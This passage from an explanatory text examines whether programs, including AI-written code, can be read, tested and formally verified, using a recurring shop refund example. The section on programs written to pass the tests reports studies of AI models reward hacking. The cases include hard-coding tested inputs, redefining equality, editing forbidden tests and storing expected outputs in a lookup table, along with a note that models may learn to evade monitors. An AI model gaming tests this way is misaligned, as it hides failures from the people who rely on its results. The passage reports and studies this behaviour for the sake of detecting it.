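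Code-like text lacks the advantages of code if nothing executes it. In *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024), a model writes what looks like the record of a running Python program, with named steps and the input and output of each, but there is no program, and the model produces every line itself. The format still helps people find mistakes, because they can examine a step separately or have the model repeat it alone. On 23 varied tasks, it was about as accurate as ordinary prose reasoning (86.4% compared with 85.5%). But nothing forces a step's output to depend only on its stated input, so Cohen and Cohen had to test for that, and found that it held for most steps. They also found wrong answers in which every step looked correct but the model had followed the wrong procedure.

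*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Chain of Code, which executes the lines an interpreter can run and has a language model imitate the interpreter for the rest. A reader of such a program needs to know which lines were executed and which the model simulated.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

A program that solves a word problem helps a reader check the answer. In mathematics, a program has also helped researchers discover something they had not asked for. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs rather than directly for solutions.

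The FunSearch paper's main example is the cap set problem. It concerns lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, which are added entry by entry, with 3 counting as 0, 4 as 1 and so on. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three add up to all zeros. For n = 2, the lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Including (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which counts as (0,0). The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n. When FunSearch appeared, mathematicians knew the exact answer only up to n = 6.

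People wrote most of the program themselves. It gives every list a priority, goes through the lists from the highest priority to the lowest, and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. They left only the function that assigns the priorities for FunSearch to improve, starting from one that gives every list the same priority. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick two priority functions from a store of earlier ones, favouring those that are short and have high scores.
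2. Put them in a prompt, with the worse one first, followed by the opening line of a third function for the language model to complete.
3. Run the new function inside the fixed program.
4. Discard it if it fails, takes too long or produces an invalid set. Otherwise, score it by the size of the cap set and add it to the store.

The store consists of separate populations, called islands, which develop independently so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. From time to time, FunSearch clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good function from a surviving island. FunSearch generated about a million new functions to reach the published results.

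For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, while the largest known before had 496. A plain list of the 512 would have proved the result equally well, since anyone can check it. The program also contained clues to how the set was built. The priority it assigned to each list depended on whether the same number appeared at matching positions from the front and the back. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the code by hand and arrived at an explicit description of the set as four groups of 128 lists.

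They learned more from a second program. Mathematicians measure how fast cap sets grow by the capacity

C = sup cₙ^(1/n)

where cₙ is the size of the largest cap set for n, and "sup" means the smallest number that none of these values exceeds. The new set shows only that C is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, which is less than the 2.2180 that mathematicians had already established by combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch therefore looked for better ways of combining them, which mathematicians call admissible sets. It found one that raised the bound slightly, to 2.2184.

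The function that generated this admissible set worked with lists of 12 numbers. Its code repeatedly compared each position with those four and eight places earlier, so it treated the positions as four groups of three. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then checked the set and found that rotating the three numbers within any group left the whole set unchanged. Nobody had told the system to look for symmetric sets. The pattern would have been much harder to see in the set's 792 lists than in the code.

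They restricted the next search to sets with this kind of symmetry. Far fewer sets have it, so FunSearch could handle longer lists, and it raised the lower bound to 2.2194 and then to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the lower bound was still far below 2.756, the best upper bound at the time.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project and agrees that it depended on readable code. It could not have happened with a system that found large cap sets but kept its method in a network's weights. But Davis gives 99.99% of the credit to Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team who noticed the symmetry. Ellenberg also co-authored the proof behind the 2.756 bound, so the exchange is evidence of what a leading expert can get from such a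 program, and most readers would get less.

Davis has other reservations about FunSearch. The language model is given two functions and produces a third without being told what problem they address, so there would be no point in asking it why a function suits cap sets. The method also needs a problem that people can split into a fixed program and one part to improve, with a score that rewards partial progress. In one of the team's own comparisons, a version that replaced the language model with hand-written rules for changing the code was far slower but eventually did better than the team had expected. Davis concluded that FunSearch was among the least promising ways of applying AI to mathematics.

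Some of FunSearch's programs needed no expert to interpret them. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch's rules usually do this only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more space left, which avoids leaving gaps too small to fill. In one test with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the common rule. People did, however, add the comments that explain the published code.

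### AlphaEvolve and the data centres

Davis's forecast has not held up well. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a successor that can revise entire codebases. The successor has the same basic loop, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as a language model that varies the better programs and an evaluator that scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the user provides instructions, some initial code and the evaluator, and that only the best correct programs go back into the store. The instructions include a description of the problem, so Davis's point about a model that doesn't know its task no longer applies.

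One of its programs helps Borg, the software that manages the work in Google's data centres. According to Google DeepMind, this simple rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and by May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. Google DeepMind also says that the code is readable, which makes it easy to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. This is the developer's own assessment, but it is plausible for a rule of this kind, because engineers can read the rule before they use it in a data centre and, if it leaves machines idle, look for the line responsible.

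The rule is an interpretable model in DARPA's sense, and it reverses the usual trade-off in the programme's chart, since people didn't have to give up performance for readability. Other results from AlphaEvolve are less legible. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can check that a circuit computes the right result without finding its design intuitive. In another project, AlphaEvolve helped improve a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid. The network now finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. The code that AlphaEvolve changed may be readable, but the plans still come from the neural network.

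Users also have to understand their own goal well enough to score solutions against it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints that they needed to express before it produced valid solutions. A scheduling rule can be readable and still fail to account for something nobody included in the score.

A run also produces many more programs than anyone will read. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, showed eight engineers and researchers a run of a similar system containing 50 programs. One complained that "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". A co-author with long experience of such systems routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT and asked what the idea was, which again means relying on an explanation that may not match the code. Liang and colleagues built an interface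 that summarises and compares the programs. Twelve people rated their understanding higher with it than with an existing interface, but such ratings don't measure how much they actually understood.

### What the search actually changes

Readers can't tell from a final program, even a readable one, whether the search discovered a new idea or adjusted an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) investigates this question using EvoTrace, a collection the researchers built from 121 runs of four systems that resemble AlphaEvolve. It contains 10,672 different programs for 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The researchers kept each program's source code, prompt and score, so they could rerun or edit any program, or give the same prompt to a model again.

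One experiment separated a program's structure from its constants. In the refund function, the constants are 30, 60 and 2, and the structure is everything else. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust only the constants, with 24 trials per program. This improved 22 of them. For 15 programs, they also compared the tuned score with the best score the original run eventually reached, and tuning alone matched or beat it in 13 cases. In one geometry task, a full run had reached 0.521, while an earlier program from that run scored 0.886 after tuning.

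So on these mathematical tasks, ordinary tuning could often have replaced the later part of the search. Other evidence suggests that the search itself also improved programs mainly by tuning, though this result alone doesn't prove it. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and adjusting constants was the most common. Changes to a program's overall design were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often.

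The systems also often restored code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier from the same lineage, usually about five steps before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Someone who saw only the rising scores would not know how much of the work was restoring old code.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave the model the same prompt ten more times. The model nearly always produced a working program, but almost never the original one, and typically recovered 76% of the original score. Not every detail of a winning program is necessarily significant, therefore, since another attempt would probably have had different details.

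These findings cover only four systems, not including AlphaEvolve, and fairly short runs of 100 steps. Researchers could make them only because the systems produce programs, which separate into structure and constants more neatly than a network's weights do. They held the structure fixed and varied the constants, which is a large-scale version of changing one line in the refund function and running it again.

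### Rules for choosing actions

The data-centre rule is a programmatic policy, a rule for choosing actions that is written as a program instead of stored in a network's weights. Researchers were building such policies well before language models could write them. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) discusses two systems from 2018, NDPS by Verma and colleagues and Viper by Bastani and colleagues. Both produce rules made of if-then-else tests. A test can combine several inputs. For example, a rule for a car might be to brake if 0.8 × speed − 0.5 × distance is more than 3.

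A good tree of such tests is hard to learn by trial and error, so both systems first train a neural network and then distil it into a simpler rule. They record what the network does in many situations and look for a tree or program that makes the same choices. The first tree or program will make some different choices and end up in situations the network never met. The systems therefore compute what the network would have done in those situations, add these choices to the examples and fit the rule again.

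Distilling a network into a simple rule, such as a decision tree, is a form of what DARPA called model induction, the strategy that LIME also follows. LIME uses a simple model to explain the network's decisions, but the network still makes them. After distillation, the simple rule can replace the network and so become an interpretable model in its own right. Rudin's objection that an approximation must be wrong somewhere then matters much less. If the tree and the network give different answers about braking, the car follows the tree, so anyone who reads the tree is reading the actual rule. The tree may drive worse than the network, but that is a separate problem. If the network still makes the decisions and the tree only explains them, the objection applies in full.

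Researchers can produce programs from a network's internal states as well as from its choices. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, on simple tasks such as adding binary numbers. They converted each network's internal states into a small set of distinct states, looked for formulas that describe how the network moves between them, and wrote the result as Python. This worked for 32 of 62 tasks. All of these tasks have short exact solutions, so the networks had something simple to learn. A large language model's weights may not contain any program that short.

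More recent systems can write programs without a network to imitate. One of them, Local Learner, writes policies for the strategy game MicroRTS by playing against its own earlier policies. Bashir and colleagues took their test programs from it. By 2023, programmatic policies had won the game's last three competitions. AlphaEvolve does something similar, using a language model to write the rules. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that previously took people months.

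### Testing whether the rules are interpretable

Papers on programmatic policies often claim that the policies are interpretable, but Bashir and colleagues found that nobody had tested this systematically. Researchers usually printed a few programs and described them as interpretable. A proper test would be expensive because it would need participants who know both programming and the game the policy plays. Bashir and colleagues also point out that a policy isn't interpretable just because it is a program, since a deep tree with many inputs is unlikely to be easy to follow.

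They proposed a cheaper test called LINT, which uses language models as readers. One model receives a program and explains it in plain language, without going through it line by line. A second model checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon. A third receives the explanation and a description of the programming language, but not the program itself, and tries to write the program again. The score measures how similarly the two programs behave:

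LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′)

Here n is the number of programs, π is an original program, π′ is its reconstruction, and B measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The third model gets five attempts, and only the best one counts.

The test would show whether an explanation of the refund function preserves its mistake on day 30. If the first model wrote "full refund within 30 days", the third might well write a function that pays £80 on that day instead of £40. The score would then fall slightly because the two functions would give different refunds.

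Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 to test ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting and calculating factorials, and deliberately unreadable programs for the same tasks, all winners of a contest for obscure code. It reconstructed all the ordinary programs and none of the obscure ones. They then took policies for MicroRTS and added lines that had no effect on how they played. The table shows how often the reconstruction chose the same action as the original:

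| Policies | Original program | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by Local Learner | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The scores fell as the programs became harder to read, as a measure of interpretability should. For Local Learner's policies, though, a different policy picked at random from the same set agreed with the original 73.3% of the time, so a high percentage is less impressive than it looks. With the most padding, the reconstructions were no closer to the originals than a random choice, although the padding did not change how the policies played.

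LINT also measures only whether a reader can recover a policy's behaviour. One original policy trained worker units in a nested loop, which gave this task priority over everything else. The reconstruction put the same instruction in an ordinary loop, without that priority. The two policies still played identically because there weren't enough resources at the start of the game for anything that would compete with training workers. A reader who relied on the explanation would have predicted this play correctly but could have been wrong about play under different starting conditions.

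Bashir and colleagues still consider studies with human readers the best test. A program that GPT-4 can explain and rebuild may still be unclear to a beginner who wants to learn from a policy, because GPT-4 may draw on more knowledge of strategy games than the beginner has. They also warn against training a system for high LINT scores, since the first model could learn to pass on the program in a form that the third model can decode but a person can't understand.

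## What tests and proofs can establish about a program

What a person learns by reading a program depends on their skill and patience. Even if the shop's owner doesn't know Python, or doesn't trust their own reading of the refund function, they can still test it or ask for a proof about it. Neither method requires anyone to understand how the function works, but each leaves some questions about the function unanswered.

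### How much a clean run of tests is worth

Suppose the owner draws n past returns at random, runs the function on each, and finds that every refund matches the policy. The function may still be wrong for some share p of all returns. In that case, the chance that n independent draws all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

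(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent random tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, all n tests would pass less than one time in twenty. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when the failure rate p is small.

| Tests passed, with no failures | Failure rate is below about | Wrong refunds this allows per million returns |
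|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If returns were spread evenly over days 0 to 90, the mistake on day 30 would affect one return in 91. A run of 100 random tests would miss it about a third of the time, and a run of 300 about 4% of the time. Rarer faults take proportionally more tests, so testing is an inefficient way to rule out a failure that happens once in a million cases.

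The bound also applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Suppose the function contained this line:

```python
    if price == 73.19: return 10 * price
```

If prices were spread evenly from a penny to £1,000, 3,000 random tests would miss the line 97% of the time, and the owner would correctly conclude that the function fails on fewer than 0.1% of returns. But that failure rate hardly matters once people can choose the inputs, because a customer who knew about the line could buy and return something priced at £73.19 every week.

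Developers usually test a few examples they have picked, rather than random inputs, and write down the expected result for each. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who doesn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either. In property-based testing, the developer states a general rule, such as "for any whole number of days from 0 to 30, the refund equals the price", and a tool generates inputs that might break it.

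Maaz and colleagues built an agent that works out such rules from a program's documentation and names, then tests them. They ran it on more than 100 popular Python packages and got 984 bug reports. Of the 50 they selected for review, 56% described real bugs. The agent also found that a function in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, sometimes returned negative numbers when it should return only positive ones. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

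### Programs written to pass the tests

The 3/n rule assumes that nobody wrote the program with those particular tests in view. A coding agent can often see the tests and run them as many times as it likes. If the owner's only test for day 30 is the £80 kettle, this version passes:

```python
def refund(price, days):
    if price == 80 and days == 30:
        return 80
    if days < 30:
        return price
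    if days <= 60:
        return price / 2
    return 0
```

A £50 toaster returned on day 30 would still get £25.

Models sometimes write code like this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. When asked for a fast version of a calculation, o3 wrote code that found the answer the grading program had already computed and returned that. In another task, its code redefined equality so that any comparison with its output was true. METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run on one task from a different set, where the model could see the whole scoring function. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the first of these plans was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

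*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests by breaking their instructions, without anyone judging each case. The researchers altered tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by expecting 3 where the instructions implied 2, and told the models to follow the instructions. Any program that passed must therefore have broken them. GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks when they came from real software projects and 2.9% when they were short, self-contained puzzles. Some models edited the tests, although the prompt forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the tested input, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly.

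On another set of impossible puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt included an instruction to stop and report any flawed test. Hiding the tests from the models brought cheating close to zero, but they then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

Newer models do similar things. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, with visible tests that checked each feature separately and hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests. When OpenAI's Codex was supposed to write a C compiler, it ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of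 the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but failed together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Also showing the agents tests that combined features did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 percentage points to 9 for the database, but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

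*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent wrote new tests based on the task's instructions and kept only those that a known correct solution passed. A second agent discarded tests for anything the instructions didn't require. At least one remaining test failed for 34.4% of the solutions, so about a third of the apparent successes were probably wrong in some respect. This figure is not a rate of cheating, because it includes solutions that merely overlooked a case and because a model judged what the instructions required.

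One of those solutions was supposed to compress data, but the benchmark's test checked only that the result was shorter. The code cut off the end of the data, which made the file useless. The comment next to the line that did this was "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible".

Anyone who reads that line can see the trick, just as they can see that `price == 80 and days == 30` exists to satisfy one test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs to look for, including code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test files. A neural network can take the same kind of shortcut without leaving any such sign. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, mentions networks that were trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans but learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and so did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A program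 that did this would need a line that used the hospital, but no weight in a network is labelled "hospital".

This advantage has limits. METR reported that a glance at the code was usually enough to spot cheating, but that some cases required familiarity with the task and careful reading. If the parts of a database don't work together, for example, there may be no single line that looks suspicious. METR also warned that if developers penalise models whenever a monitor catches them cheating, the models may learn to cheat in ways it can't detect. The advantage also disappears when a program is too long for anyone to read.

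### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns only the program's behaviour and some programs have it while others don't. An owner who distrusts both readers and tests therefore can't replace them with a tool that takes any program and always answers correctly whether it follows the refund policy.

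The proof builds on an older result, that no method can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. If a function `halts` could do this, someone could write a program, `contrary`, that takes a program's text as input and uses `halts` to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. `contrary` then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When given its own text, `contrary` would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so `halts` can't exist.

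Now suppose there were a tool that could tell whether any program follows the refund policy. Take any program P and any input x, and write:

```python
def disguised(price, days):
    run(P, x)
    return correct_refund(price, days)
```

If P stops on x, this function goes on to pay the correct refund. If P never stops, the function never pays anything. The tool's verdict on `disguised` would therefore reveal whether P stops on x, and no tool can do that for every P and x. The same argument works for other behavioural properties, with a program that has the property in place of `correct_refund`. (If a program that never returns anything already has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.)

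So the theorem rules out a single method that handles every program, always finishes and is always right. People can still prove things about a particular program. For example, the owner can settle the question for the refund function on days 0 to 90 by running it 91 times at each price. A tool may also decline to answer in hard cases. When a model generates the code, the shop can insist on a program that comes with a proof, and the model can write the program in a form that makes the proof easy.

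### From type checking to proof

Type checking is the weakest of the common automatic checks. It confirms, usually without running the program, that each operation receives the kind of data it can handle. If the refund function declares that `price` is a number, a type checker will reject code that passes text instead, the mistake that made the function fail on day 45. But it will accept both `days < 30` and `days <= 30`, because each compares two numbers.

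Static analysis also examines the program's text, but it can track which values each variable might take. Given that `price` lies between 0 and 1,000, an analyser can work out that the refund does too, and that the function never divides by zero. Because of Rice's theorem, a tool that handles all programs has to approximate, and one designed to miss no faults raises false alarms. For example, if `days` is between −10 and 10, a simple analyser checking `100 / (days * days + 1)` multiplies the two ranges, calculates that `days * days` lies between −100 and 100, and warns of a division by zero that can't happen. Other tools raise fewer false alarms but miss some real faults.

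Formal verification is the strongest of these checks. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and a machine checks a proof that the program meets it. For the refund function, part of the specification could be:

for every price ≥ 0 and every whole number of days with 0 ≤ days ≤ 30, refund(price, days) = price

A program called a solver can prove this by looking for a counterexample. The original function pays the full price only if `days < 30`, so a counterexample is a number that is at most 30 but not less than 30, and the solver finds 30. After the correction to `<=`, a counterexample would have to be at most 30 and also greater than 30. No such number exists, which proves the statement for every price and every day in the range without running the function.

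Programs with loops are harder to verify, because the solver can't follow a loop that might repeat any number of times. The programmer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after each repetition, such as "the total equals the sum of the refunds processed so far". Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post about a programming language designed for verified software, says that most developers have never learned the logic that such annotations require. It also illustrates the effort of writing whole proofs with CompCert, a verified compiler for C whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

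The standard example of how much work formal verification takes is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

### The proofs of October 2026

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody could read that much, but people don't need to because the core of a proof checker called Rocq verified the proofs.

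The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library has entry points for this purpose, which are small programs that take an input and pass it to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that these programs, once compiled, exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check developers wrote into the code). The proofs treat each program as running alone, in a single thread and with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

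The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could try only a negligible share. The proofs cover all of these inputs, including any that an attacker might choose. But they don't cover other ways of using the libraries or show that the libraries give the right results. The faulty refund function would pass such a test, since it pays £40 on day 30 without crashing. Where Claude had to repair a bug first, the proof applies to the repaired version, not the one people had been using.

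The people who verified seL4 proved that its code does what a detailed specification requires, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes. Still, the effort fell drastically, from 20 person-years for one small kernel to a few weeks for 123 libraries. The weaker properties also matter, because attackers often exploit memory errors to take control of a computer.

Claude's proofs are also about the compiled programs rather than their source code, so they hold even if the compiler has a bug or has been tampered with, as Thompson's was. No proof could have shown that Thompson's compiled login program met a specification of who may log in. RISC-V is much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, but eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof for a complete x86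 program running under Linux.

### Proofs about neural networks

An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops, so Rice's theorem does not prevent proofs about it. Such proofs are difficult partly because of the network's size. In a common design, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With 300 such units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, and a proof has to account for all of them somehow. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential work in the worst case.

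They nevertheless proved useful properties of networks of about that size, which were designed to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that the network doesn't classify a situation as clear of conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within certain distances and speeds. They could state this property because the inputs were quantities such as distance, angle and speed.

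With photographs, the larger problem is that nobody can write the specification. There is no formula for which arrangements of pixels show a husky. Researchers therefore usually prove robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image x don't change the network's answer:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, label(x′) = label(x)

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A proof of robustness doesn't establish that the original answer was right, since a network that labelled every picture a wolf would be perfectly robust. People want to know things like whether a large language model will give dangerous advice, but there is no formula for that and no practical way to carry out the proof.

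### A proof is only as good as its specification

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* goes further, claiming that people would no longer need to review the code.

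They may not need to review the code, but somebody has to review the specification, which is easy to get wrong. If a shop proves only that "the refund never exceeds the price", a function that always returns zero would satisfy the specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of tasks for testing whether AI systems can write verified programs. They found arguable errors in the reference specifications of 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. In other cases, two specifications differed because each formalised a defensible reading of the same description. A shop owner's request for refunds "within 30 days" can also be read in more than one way.

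The agent built by Maaz and colleagues made a similar mistake about Easter. It reported a bug in a Python function that calculates the date, because the result was not a Sunday in some years. The maintainers replied that this was intended, since the function can use the older Julian calendar. The rule that Easter falls on a Sunday seems safe, but only people who knew what the function was for could explain why it didn't apply.

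In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells formal verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles observes that a person can easily check a bug report, while a verification claim depends on definitions, a model of the machine and the prover itself. An error in any of these can undermine the proof. Proving properties of the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still depends on models of the processor and of Linux.

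The same dispute extends to the safety of AI as a whole. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control AI far more capable than people, because even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. People would only have to run the proof checker, without understanding the system or finding the proof themselves. Part of their plan is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code that is easier to verify. Michaud and colleagues later did this for very small networks.

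*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task of guaranteeing that an AI is safe into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a claim that harm is impossible.

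In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols rather than the world, and that nobody has an accurate enough model of the things people most want to protect. Proving that a new molecule will harm nobody, for example, would require a model of the human body good enough to predict the molecule's effects, and accurate data about the people exposed to it.

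The results from October 2026 support the advocates on one point, which is that AI has made proofs much easier to find. Dickson's objection still stands. A model of a RISC-V processor can be nearly exact because engineers designed RISC-V and published its definition, but no such definition exists for a human body or an economy. For now, proof looks most useful for the software around an AI system, such as the code that limits which files it can open or how much money it can spend.

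### Accountability without the source code

A customer may have no access to the shop's program. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a decision-maker to account.

Publishing a program isn't sufficient because even experts can misread code, and testing and analysis have the limits described above. Publication also doesn't prove that the shop used that program for a particular customer's kettle. If the decision involved chance, as in the lottery for American visas that Kroll and colleagues discuss, nobody can reproduce it without the random numbers. Disclosure can also do harm. A tax authority that published its rules for choosing whom to audit would help people avoid audits, and checking a decision may require disclosing other people's private data.

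It isn't necessary because cryptography can establish some facts about a program without revealing it. The shop would proceed as follows:

1. Before it decides any refunds, it publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the program and a secret random key. Nobody can work out the program from the commitment, and the shop can't later find a different program that matches it.
2. For each return, it makes a similar commitment to the data it used, and to any random numbers.
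3. With each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can check from this that the committed program produces that result from the committed data, but they learn nothing else about either.

The customer then knows that the shop fixed its rule in advance and didn't make an exception for this kettle, a property that Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. A court could still order the shop to reveal the program and use the commitment to confirm that the shop handed over the right one.

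Procedural regularity doesn't make the rule correct. A shop that used the faulty function could give every customer a valid proof that it had followed the same procedure for everyone, and customers who returned a kettle on day 30 would still get £40. To rule that out, the shop would have to prove a property of the rule itself, such as that it gives a full refund up to and including day 30. The shop could prove this without publishing the program, but someone has to decide that a return on day 30 should get a full refund.

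## Whether people can read the code that AI now writes

The shop's owner can read the six-line refund function in a minute or two. Coding agents now write programs of hundreds of thousands of lines. Even if every line is clear, such a program can go into use without anyone having read it, and a mistake like the one on day 30 is visible only to someone who looks at the line that contains it.

### How long reading would take

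In 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into the language Rust. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the original had about 535,000 lines and the work took 11 days. At a careful 400 lines an hour, one person reading a program of that size would need

535,000 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,338 hours

or about 33 working weeks of 40 hours.

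The rate of 400 lines an hour is a rule of thumb from code review, in which someone other than the author examines a proposed change before the team accepts it. SmartBear, which sells software for code review, studied reviews at Cisco in the 2000s and advised reviewers to stay below 300 to 500 lines an hour, because they missed more faults when they went faster. This is a single study by a seller, and it covered changes written by people. For a rough comparison, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 32 software practitioners had up to ten minutes for each file of about 77 lines. Anyone who read to the end therefore read at least 460 lines an hour. The experiment didn't measure how many faults the practitioners found, so that pace may have been too fast.

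The true rate could easily be half or double this, and it depends on the code. But the conclusion survives even a large error:

| Lines read per hour | Hours for 535,000 lines | People needed to finish in 11 eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,675 | 31 |
| 400 | 1,338 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 535 | 7 |

One person reading day and night for those 11 days would have to get through more than 2,000 lines an hour.

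In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of the developers reported reading every line of AI-generated code. When allowed to use AI, the developers in the study spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Osmani cites this figure in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) and remarks that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully.

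How much of a program people have to read depends on what they want to know. To find out the refund for a kettle returned on day 30, the owner needs to read only the refund function, with some assurance that nothing else in the program changes the amount. But if the question is whether the program sends customers' addresses to strangers, any line could contain the code that does it, so reading only half of the program establishes very little.

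### How readable the code is

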